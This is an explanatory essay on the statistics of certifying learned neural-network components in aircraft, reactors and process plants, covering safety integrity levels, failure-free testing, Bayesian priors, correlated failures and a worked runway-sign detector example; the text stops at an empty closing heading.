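# Why average error rates mislead when certifying learned components in physical plants

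## What regulators ask of a controller, and what an average error rate leaves out

Certification is the procedure by which a public authority decides that an aircraft, a nuclear reactor or a chemical works is safe enough to operate. Much of the evidence concerns which parts can fail, how often they are likely to fail, and what then happens to the people nearby. For a long time these parts were pumps, valves, relays and circuit boards, and later conventional software. Engineers now propose to add learned components, usually neural networks, to control or protection systems. A learned component gets its behaviour from fitting to data or from trial and error. Its developers most often report an average error rate, which is the share of inputs, drawn from some stated mix, on which the output is wrong. This figure resembles the failure rates that regulators already use, so it is easy to confuse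 the two.

### Plants, controllers and protection systems

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant, such as an aircraft, a reactor or a distillation column. A controller reads sensors on the plant and acts on it in response. A flight control computer does this ten or more times a second. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each action changes the plant's state and therefore the controller's next reading.

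A protection system is separate from this loop. It acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, for example by dropping control rods into a reactor core to stop the chain reaction. Each such job is a safety function. Engineers specify what the function must do and how likely it must be to do it. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, calls these the safety function requirements and the safety integrity requirements.

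If something goes wrong in a reactor, operators can shut it down. This stops the chain reaction, although the core still needs cooling. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent to shutdown. Rausand notes that in some situations a safe state exists only while something keeps controlling the plant.

### Failures on demand and failures per hour

Safety targets are therefore set as a probability of failure on demand for functions that act only when called on, and as a number of dangerous failures per hour for functions that run continuously. The 61508 Association (2024), an industry group, describes the on-demand kind as the most common in the process industry. IEC 61508, the international standard on electronic safety systems, sorts both kinds into four safety integrity levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the bands. Level 1 covers 10⁻²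 to 10⁻¹ failures per demand, or 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to level 4 at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The on-demand figure for hardware is already an average over time. Suppose a shut-off valve sticks on average once in a million hours and technicians test it once a year. If it sticks, it stays stuck until the next test, on average half a year later. The chance that a demand finds it stuck is then roughly half the failure rate times the test interval, or 0.0044, which falls in level 2. The calculation assumes that when the valve sticks is unrelated to the kind of emergency that later requires it, which is often a fair assumption for a valve.

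Aviation mainly uses failures per flight hour, and the permitted number depends on the harm a failure would cause. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aircraft in the United States. Its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to satisfy the rule on aircraft systems and gives the following scale.

| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most on the order of |
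|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress or possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA recounts the rather rough origin of the last number in an appendix. In the 1960s the British authority certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated that a tenth of these came from aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed there were no more than a hundred separate catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally, giving 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The FAA has kept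 the value because the aircraft certified under it, by numerical and qualitative methods together, have had an acceptable service record.

The FAA defines the "average probability per flight hour" of a condition as the number of times it is likely to occur over the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. This averages over every flight, season and airport. The FAA does not rely on the average alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, almost regardless of how improbable that failure is, and an applicant who calculates a probability of 10⁻⁹ has still not complied if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

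### Random and systematic failure

These numbers were developed for random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular bearing will wear out or chip will burn out, but engineers can measure the failure rate across a large population of such parts. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or manufacture, and they recur whenever the same circumstances do. Software fails only systematically. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out or break, and that its faults are present from the start.

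Aircraft certification does not assign software a failure rate. The FAA distinguishes errors, such as a mistake in design, from failures, which errors may cause. For a simple device, engineers can find the errors by testing every case. For a complex one, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can enumerate all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. It then accepts development assurance instead, which is planned, documented work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. Each function gets a development assurance level, from A for catastrophic consequences down to E for none, and higher levels require more rigour. According to the airborne software standard, DO-178C, as quoted by Daniels and Tudor, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The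 standard's committee had looked at methods for predicting software reliability and did not trust their results.

Ladkin and Littlewood disagree and defend statistical arguments about software, which IEC 61508 allows. They reason that although a program always fails in the same circumstances, nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, so its failures form a random process. Daniels and Tudor reply with counterexamples. A program with a 16-bit counter may run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles leap days, started on 1 March 2016, would have run without fault for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020.

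If the second program is wrong for the whole of 29 February, it is wrong on one day in 1,461, an error rate of about 7 in 10,000. That is a well-defined probability, so Ladkin and Littlewood have a point. But it describes no actual day, because the chance of failure is zero on 1,460 days and on the remaining one every copy of the program fails together. The dispute is less about whether a probability exists than about how it may be used, and the same dispute arises with neural networks.

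Aviation deliberately left failure probabilities out for software, but they are returning for learned components because development assurance fits those components badly. Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check it. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain that this breaks down for a network because it may contain millions of parameters, training sets them automatically, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. They propose treating the network as a black box and computing its probability of failure over the conditions in which it will operate. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, also enters a failure probability for a network in a fault tree, the diagram engineers use to calculate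 how component failures combine, and acknowledges that this departs from convention. Regulators are still writing their rules for learned components. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) described their joint principles on AI as neither requirements nor guidance.

### How a fixed network fails

A fixed network is one whose training ended before installation. Its parameters no longer change, so the same input always gives the same output. If the output for some input is wrong once, it will be wrong every time that input recurs. The inputs that give wrong outputs make up the component's failure region.

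Nothing inside such a component is random. What varies is which input arrives, and the operational profile describes this by giving the probability with which each kind of input arises in real use. Write Pr(x) for the probability of input x, and let w(x) be 1 if the output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Pai then defines the probability of failure, in slightly different notation, as

p = Σ w(x) · Pr(x)

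with the sum running over all possible inputs. (For continuous inputs an integral takes its place.) Every input outside the failure region contributes nothing, so p is simply the total probability that the operational profile places on the failure region. For a component that gives yes-or-no answers, Pai also proves that p equals what machine learning researchers call the generalisation error, counting each wrong answer as one. The error rate on a test set is an estimate of it, provided that the test set follows the operational profile.

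So p depends on both the component and the profile. The sum also reduces a whole region of the input space to a single number, which doesn't show where that region lies or whether its inputs tend to arrive together.

### Where the average misleads

Suppose a learned component in a chemical plant's protection system fails on average once in 10,000 demands. By that average, it sits at the strict end of level 3. Two components can share this average but fail in different circumstances. Component A fails once in 10,000 on every kind of demand. Component B fails only in leaks that happen while one particular sensor is away for repair. Such leaks make up 1 in 1,000 demands, and B fails in one tenth of them, so its average failure rate is also 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

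When there is a leak and a sensor is missing, A's chance of failure is still 1 in 10,000, but B's is 1 in 10. B's average failure rate therefore depends on how often that situation occurs. At a sister plant with poorer maintenance, where 1 demand in 20 is a leak with that sensor missing, the same component fails on 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of demands. That is fifty times the certified figure and only good enough for level 2. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 accident as a real case of this kind, in which a small change of operational profile from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on how the software behaved.

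Random testing does little to distinguish the two components. In 10,000 test demands drawn from the original profile, about ten would be leaks with the sensor missing. The expected number of failures is one for either component, and each has a 37% chance of showing none. A thousand tests of leaks with the sensor missing would distinguish them, with about a hundred failures from B and probably none from A, but the tester would have to know to test that case.

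Aviation regulators have faced this problem with hardware, and they limit how far an applicant may average. If a failure matters only in certain phases of flight, the FAA wants the target met in those phases, without averaging the risk over the whole flight. For conditions the aircraft is designed to handle, such as flight on instruments in cloud, the applicant should usually assume that the condition has a probability of 1. An applicant who multiplies the probability of a condition by the probability of a system failure has to make sure that the two are independent, or account for the dependence. Applying these rules to component B would immediately expose the one-in-ten figure.

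These rules require a condition that somebody has identified. Every engineer lists "in cloud", but an image-recognition network might fail under some combination of sun angle, wet tarmac and faded paint that nobody has listed, and an assessor can't assign a probability of 1 to a condition nobody has identified. The independence rule is even harder to satisfy, because the input alone determines whether a fixed network fails.

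#### Failures that arrive together

The simplest way to turn an error rate per input into a risk over time is to treat errors on different inputs as independent. If each output is wrong with probability p, the chance of at least one wrong output in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli use this model to show how strict a limit on failure becomes for a fast controller. At ten inputs a second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight allows an error probability of only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

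Successive inputs to a real controller are seldom independent. One camera image of a runway is nearly the same as the one before it, and Pai concedes that the outputs for such a sequence are not independent either. For a given average error rate, failures that come in runs affect fewer flights than failures scattered one by one. But long runs do more damage, because many plants, such as aircraft and tanks of liquid, respond slowly enough to tolerate a single wrong output. In a closed loop, a wrong action can also make a run longer by pushing the plant towards states where the next input is in the failure region too.

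The same holds for repeated attempts and for duplicated channels. Suppose the protection system gets a second try. If component A's second input is a fresh draw from the profile, the probability of two failures in succession is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. With component B, the leak is still there and the sensor is still missing on the second try. If the second input is a fresh draw from leaks of that kind, the probability of a double failure is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher. If the second input is identical to the first, the second try doesn't help either component, and the probability stays at 10⁻⁴.

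Replacing the second try with a second channel that runs a copy of the network does not change the arithmetic. Engineers build very reliable systems from moderately reliable parts mainly through redundancy, and Butler and Finelli stress that the calculation depends on the parts failing independently. When several channels fail from one shared cause, the result is called a common-cause failure. The FAA's definition of a "single failure" includes any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent. Two copies of one network that receive the same image therefore count as one item. If their joint failure would be catastrophic, the design is unacceptable however low the average error rate is.

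An average failure rate also does not show whether failures across a fleet happen together. The FAA's measure divides all the failures in the life of an aircraft type by all its hours, so a hundred failures over thirty years and a hundred failures on one afternoon give the same rate. Worn bearings practically never cause a hundred failures in an afternoon, but a thousand copies of one network could do so after a single shared change in their inputs, perhaps from a new design of runway sign or an update to the software that processes the camera images.

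#### Inputs that somebody chooses

Everything so far assumes that inputs arrive by a natural process that a profile can describe. That assumption fails when an adversary chooses the inputs. If an attacker can find an input in the failure region and deliver it, Pr(x) no longer reflects weather and traffic. The attacker can put all the probability on the failure region, and p becomes 1, whether the original average was one in 10,000 or one in a billion, and whether the failures were spread out like A's or bunched like B's.

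Inputs that make a neural network fail are easier to find than one might expect. Durand and colleagues list as a major failure mode that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, which adversarial attacks exploit. Getting such an input to the network may be much harder. They think it unlikely that anyone could interfere in this way with an aircraft camera's images of a whole airport, but they still want robustness to small changes checked because such changes also occur in normal operation. Pai would go further and count failures under disturbed or abnormal inputs in the same overall error rate, by describing those inputs in the profile. That seems reasonable for a dirty lens or a noisy sensor, because somebody could measure how often each occurs, but an attack by someone who has studied the network has no such frequency.

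The aviation scale was also not meant to cover attackers. The FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the "external events" that a safety analysis has to consider, and lists separate industry documents on airworthiness security. An applicant could therefore meet the probability target without examining any inputs an attacker might choose.

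## Statistical theory of failure-free testing

When no attacker chooses the inputs, engineers can test a learned component by drawing demands from its operational profile and counting the wrong outputs. For a safety function, they hope to find none. A run without failures makes a high probability of failure implausible, though it does not prove that the probability is zero. A short calculation gives the number of failure-free demands needed to support a particular claim.

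### From clean runs to claims

Suppose a component fails on each demand with probability p, independently of all other demands. It passes n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A run of only 1/p demands is weak evidence, since it leaves the 37% chance of passing that components A and B had. An assessor therefore chooses a much smaller probability α and makes the run long enough that a component exactly at the claimed limit would get through it with probability α. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for n gives

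n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

With p = 10⁻³ and α = 0.01, n is 4,603 demands. Assessors call this 99% confidence (1 − α). For small p, the formula is close to 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 3/p at 95%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for each safety integrity level. A claim of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands, which is laborious but possible for a protection system. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000), engineers ran a test of this size on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 6.6/p demands at 99% confidence.

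The 99% means a component that fails to meet the limit would pass such a test at most once in a hundred tries. The probability that this particular component meets the limit also depends on how plausible that was before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two kinds of confidence mean radically different things, although people base decisions on both.

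### Billions of hours

Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or roughly 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli used a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once every ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce the first failure, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system.

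Supporting their limit of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input at 95% confidence takes about 10¹⁵ correct outputs in a row. Cheap computing has made it more practical to run that many tests. A network that needs a millisecond per image could process them in about three and a half years on 10,000 processors. Finding 10¹⁵ independent images that follow the operational profile, with the right answer for each, would be much harder.

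Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the trend can also require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli fitted such a reliability growth model to a program from an earlier experiment, whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required reliability, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood explains that faults causing frequent failures appear early, while the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have appeared only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team that retrains a network on every failure it finds and then projects the falling error rate relies on the same kind of extrapolation.

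In 1993, as Littlewood recounts, he and Lorenzo Strigini showed that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure has only an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. This result follows if one assumes, before testing, that all failure rates are equally likely. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, compares the 10⁵ hours that a manufacturer can test with the roughly 10⁹ hours that all aircraft of one type will fly. On the same assumption, an aircraft type that completes 10⁵ test hours without failure has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of flying the 10⁹ hours without one.

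Testing alone can support the claims made for many protection systems, but not the claim made in aviation for catastrophic failures. Both conclusions assume that the test data are independent, which is often untrue for a learned component.

### Images from the same flight

Suppose engineers record 200 flights with 5,000 runway images each, and a network gets all million images right. If the images were independent, they would support a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. But images from one flight share an airport, the weather, the light and a camera, so an error on one makes errors on the others more likely. Survey statisticians describe such clusters with a correlation ρ. It is 0 when outcomes within a flight are no more alike than outcomes from different flights, and 1 when a whole flight succeeds or fails together. If there are N images in all and m in each flight, the number of independent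 images that would estimate the error rate equally well is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1 the denominator is 500.9, and the million images are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. Taking more images on the same flights hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 200/0.1 = 2,000. Another 200 flights would double it.

This formula concerns the precision of an estimated error rate, but an example suggests that it also holds for a run with no errors. Suppose the network errs only on occasional bad flights, where it gets one image in ten wrong, much as component B failed on one in ten of its difficult demands. Then ρ is about 0.1. A bad flight of 5,000 images would almost certainly include an error, so the clean record shows that none of the 200 flights was bad. At 95% confidence, bad flights could still make up 3/200, or 1.5%, of all flights. Since one image in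 ten is wrong on those flights, the upper limit on the overall error rate is 0.0015, the same as for 2,000 independent images with no errors.

Other patterns with the same correlation are less severe. If the error rate varies smoothly from flight to flight, following a beta distribution, the same record is worth about 11,000 independent images. The engineers can't determine the pattern, or even ρ, from the record because it contains no errors to correlate. They have to get ρ from another source, such as the errors of an earlier network. And if many of the flights went to the same airport in the same week, the flights are not independent either.

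### New surroundings and retrained networks

A test with no failures supports a claim about the sum of w(x) · Pr(x), where w(x) indicates whether input x gives a wrong output and Pr(x) is the probability of that input. The claim may no longer hold if either factor changes.

A new airport, a new season or a replacement camera changes Pr(x). If no input becomes more than k times as likely as it was in the test, the probability of failure rises at most k-fold, so an engineer who can justify a value of k can still use some of the test evidence. This bound does not cover inputs that never occurred in the test. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a special combination of inputs. The operating records do not contain that combination, because nobody thinks of maintenance as operation. If it occasionally arises in a new installation, the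 software stops performing its normal function there, even though the inputs match the old ones in every other respect. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require the future distribution of inputs to be identical to the past one. Taken literally, this requirement rules out almost any claim about a camera, because no future image will match an old one pixel for pixel, so in practice somebody has to argue which differences matter.

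Such arguments can miss things. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

The theory also requires the output to depend only on the present input. A fixed network that keeps no memory between images satisfies this condition more easily than most conventional software does. The probability of failure must stay constant, which excludes a network that keeps learning in service. Finally, the testers must detect every failure. In image recognition, this depends heavily on the people who label the images, because a wrong label that matches a wrong output hides an error.

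Retraining changes w(x). Littlewood argues that even after an ordinary repair to safety-critical software, it is conservative to treat the program as new and count only the failure-free running since the repair. A bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, however good its earlier record. The argument is stronger for networks. A programmer's repair usually changes a few lines, and colleagues can trace what those lines affect. Retraining can change every parameter, and so can change the output for any input, including inputs that the old network handled correctly in every test. A developer who retrains each month therefore restarts the count each month, unless there is some other reason to think the new network is no worse than the old one.

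### Adding what the engineers already know

The analysis so far treats the component as a black box. Engineers usually know something about how it works and how carefully they built it, and Bayesian inference can use that knowledge. The assessor expresses beliefs about p as a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when a test shows no failures, the result depends heavily on the parts they can't justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City University in London did much to develop, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then gives the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could produce.

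Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the component has no faults at all. The most unfavourable way to distribute the remaining 1 − θ is to put all of it on a component that fails just more often than the limit p. Such a component breaks the claim, yet has the best chance of passing the test. After n failure-free demands, Bayes' rule gives

confidence that the limit holds = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

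With θ = 0.9 and p = 10⁻³, a faulty component passes 2,397 demands with probability 0.091. The confidence is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.091), or 99%. The same formula gives the other entries below.

| Prior probability of no faults | Clean demands for 10⁻³ at 99% | Clean hours for 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No prior (the classical formula) | 4,603 | 3.0 billion |
| 0.1 | 6,789 | 5.1 billion |
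| 0.5 | 4,593 | 2.9 billion |
| 0.9 | 2,397 | 0.75 billion |
| 0.95 | 1,650 | 0 |

A strong prior halves the failure-free testing that a protection system needs. For the aviation target, it cuts the testing from 3 billion hours to 750 million, which is still far too many. The required testing drops to zero only when the prior alone reaches the confidence the assessor wanted, and the claim then rests entirely on the prior.

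Zhao and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that the failure rate is very low but not necessarily zero, and apply it to self-driving cars. They calculate how many miles without a fatal accident would show, at 95% confidence, that a car is as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The classical method requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. When accidents occur, the conservative method requires many more miles than the classical one. To show that the car's rate is at least 20% below the human rate with 43 fatal events, the more confident assessor would need 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the classical method.

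Their method can also apply evidence from an old version to a new one. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million clean miles and the developers are 99% sure that the new one is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If they are only 80% sure, and even that may be hard to defend for a retrained network, it needs about 170 million. This is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the old version's assessment started from a direct belief that it was extremely safe, while the new one's starts only from a belief that it compares well with the old.

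#### Predicting survival

Rushby uses a fault-free prior for a different purpose, to predict whether a fleet will get through its next period of service. If a faulty component fails on each demand with probability q, the chance of surviving n demands is

θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ

This never falls below θ, however large n becomes. Past failure-free operation raises it further by making the worst values of q less likely. With θ = 0.9 and the most unfavourable q, a component that has completed some period without failure has at least a 97% chance of completing another of the same length. Without the prior, Littlewood and Strigini's result gave 50%. Rushby therefore suggests that flight tests could cover the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, and that those months could then support the claim for the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical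 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that formalises this idea for road vehicles as "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of deployment is tied to a lower limit on the chance of failure-free operation over the next period.

The scheme still exposes passengers to whatever risk remains at each stage. As Rushby points out, a prior of 0.9 also means about one aircraft type in ten would have faults.

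#### Whether a network can earn the prior

For conventional software, a prior of 0.9 would come from close scrutiny of the requirements, design and code, and from the record of similar systems that passed similar scrutiny. Rushby objects that machine learning offers only training data to scrutinise. Anyone who chose to believe that a network generalises correctly from its data would still need a measure of whether the data left out any kind of situation, and Rushby knows of no good one.

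Most image-recognition networks get some of their test images wrong, and a single wrong output is enough to show that a component has faults, so θ is zero from the start. The weaker belief that Zhao and colleagues use avoids this problem, but it needs evidence that the failure rate is already near the target, which is what the assessor set out to find. They suggest basing the prior instead on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning that can stop the vehicle and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The prior then describes the vehicle with its backup and does not support a claim about the network alone.

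### Admitting doubt about independence

The Bayesian calculations above still assume independent demands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor be unsure about that. They use a model with two parameters, the probability of failure x and the probability λ that one failure follows directly on another. The chance of n successes in a row is

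(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, the outcomes are independent and the probability of passing n demands without failure reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ is larger than x, failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). If a network's errors last for 20 images on average, λ is 0.95, and a million clean images provide about as much evidence as 50,000 independent ones. When λ is 1, every outcome repeats the first, so extra demands add no evidence. A component with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 then has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of any length.

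Salako and Zhao apply this to a target of 10⁻⁴, which assessors had used for a secondary protection system at Sizewell B. Their hypothetical assessors are initially between 60% and 83% sure that the system meets the target, and give a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation. At first, the conservative confidence rises almost exactly as it would if the tests were independent. As failure-free demands accumulate, it drops below the confidence under independence, peaks, and then falls towards zero. This shortfall is due to the 5% probability of positive correlation, since the possibility of negative correlation has no visible effect.

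More successes can reduce confidence because a very long run without failures may mean that the tests are poor. If the tests are independent, such a run is unlikely for a component with any ordinary failure probability, even a small one. The run is much easier to explain if the tests are all easy or the checking program can't recognise a failure, and after enough successes this becomes the more probable explanation. The assessor can test it directly, for instance by planting known errors to see whether the checks catch them. A reason to believe that the component has no faults also helps, because a fault-free component would produce the same clean run. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which adding such a belief brings the two calculations much closer together, but the belief is hard to justify for a network.

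The companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), extends the analysis to tests in which some failures occur. The effect of doubting that the tests are independent ranges from negligible to substantial, depending on the details. In some cases, a system with no failures warrants less confidence than it would with a few.

### Dividing the input space into cells

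Another way to get more out of a limited set of test images is to try many small variations of each one. Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turn this into an estimate of the overall probability of misclassification. They start by measuring how far apart two inputs with different correct answers always are in the data, and cut the input space into cells smaller than that distance, so that each cell should have a single correct answer. They fit a smooth curve to operational data to estimate the probability Opᵢ that an input falls in cell i. Then they draw random inputs inside the cell and record the share λᵢ that the network gets wrong (a different λ from Salako and Zhao's). The estimate is

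p = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

which is the earlier sum over inputs, with cells in place of single inputs. A network that is fragile in a rarely visited corner scores better than one that is equally fragile where most inputs fall.

They first tried the method on artificial data. A network had to sort points in a square, divided into 62,500 cells, into two classes, and it misclassified 1.8% of its test points. The average error over all cells was 0.30%. Weighting by the operational profile raised it to 0.4891%, because the network erred mostly near the boundary between the classes, where many of the points lay. Their upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, barely above that estimate. The limit agrees with their formula only if the figure they list as a variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

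Images have too many pixels for anyone to test every cell, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, and test a random sample of cells. On two standard sets of small images, networks with ordinary training had a higher average error within cells than on the test set. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains a network on images altered to fool it, reduced the errors within cells, but on one set it also raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3%. On a wheeled robot that had to recognise signs, the same training reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to 0.81. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a loss can cancel the gain in robustness.

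The method depends on seven stated assumptions. A particularly awkward one here is that the network's own majority answer is correct in any cell without labelled data, and many cells have none. If such a cell lies entirely inside a failure region, the network gives the same wrong answer throughout and the cell gets a perfect score. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong where such regions exist, and suggest paying people to label more cells. They also assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that the data follow the operational profile, although developers often collect equal amounts of training data for each class.

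*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) extends the approach to language models and replaces that last assumption. The operational profile gives the frequency of each task, and a separate distribution describes the wordings and formats in which people present it. When that distribution is unknown, Zhao proposes taking the worst result over a set of plausible ones. This is a research plan that nobody has yet tested as a whole. In one of the studies behind it, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, and changing only the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed its estimated reliability. The researchers chose the mixes for illustration and had not measured how often real users bring either task.

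## A worked calculation for a runway-sign detector

Assessors use these methods to estimate how often a finished component fails. Designers also have to start from a safety target and work out what error rate a network may have. Pai does this for an emergency braking system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft comes near a restricted area. A forward-facing camera films the scene, and a neural network searches each image for No Entry signs.

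### From the safety target to twelve images

The derivation starts from the harm a missing warning could do. Pai adopts an earlier assessment that rates this harm as minor because the pilots are watching for the signs themselves. That rating permits a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) gives the same rating to a similar system that only informs the pilots. A version that helps to steer an autonomous aircraft would need development assurance level A or B, the two strictest.

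A fault tree then allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the network fails to detect. An average flight encounters two runway signs, so the limit for each is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The system collects twelve images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, in any order. It misses the sign if the network overlooks it in seven or more. The number of images depends on the aircraft's speed. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot needs to react and another 20 metres while braking. If detection starts 85 metres from the sign, 19 metres are left for collecting images, which the aircraft crosses in about 1.2 seconds. At ten images a second, that is enough time for twelve images.

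### The binomial sum

Pai treats the twelve images as independent trials, each with the same probability p that the network overlooks the sign. The probability of missing the sign altogether is then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven overlooked images is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight overlooked images add 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the remaining terms add less than 2 × 10⁻⁷. The sum is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The sum reaches the limit when p is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

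By this formula, a network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten gives a system that misses one sign in 20,000. With a network that overlooks the sign in one image out of fifty, the system would miss fewer than one sign in a billion. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the assumption that the network's errors on different images are independent.

Pai's calculation revises one in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The earlier calculation used a Poisson distribution, which Pai considers weakly justified here. It allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image and required five detections in twelve images to confirm a sign. By the binomial formula, a detector with that miss rate would fail to confirm about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the limit.

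### When the misses cluster

All twelve images come from about 1.2 seconds of taxiing, during which the sun, the dirt on the lens and the paint on the sign hardly change. Suppose glare affects 1% of approaches, and on those the network misses the sign in 90% of images. For the average miss rate per image to be 0.1, the rate on the other approaches must be about 0.092. The system then misses about 3 signs in 100,000 without glare and nearly every sign with it. Overall it misses about one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit, even though the network meets its requirement of 0.1 per image.

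Improving the average does not necessarily help. If the developers retrain the network until it makes no mistakes outside glare, the average miss rate falls to 0.009, less than a tenth of what the requirement allows, but the system still misses one sign in 100. If the miss rate on ordinary approaches is instead 0.1, glare on only one approach in 6,700 is enough to use up the whole margin. That glare raises the average from 0.1 to 0.1001, a difference that no ordinary test of image accuracy would detect.

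If the detector always succeeds or fails on all twelve images together, the system misses one sign in ten, the same rate as with a single image.

In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) explain why failures normally cluster in control software. The software's inputs follow a nearly continuous path through the input space, and inputs that cause failure are often adjacent, so one failure suggests that the path has entered a failure region.

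They also point out that ignoring such clustering in operation makes a reliability estimate too pessimistic. This holds only where a single wrong output counts as a system failure. The sign detector can tolerate six errors in twelve images but not seven, so clustering makes it less reliable, as in the glare example. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues argue in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* that one has to define failure over successive outputs for controlled systems, because these can usually tolerate a short burst of errors.

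#### Evidence from road vehicles

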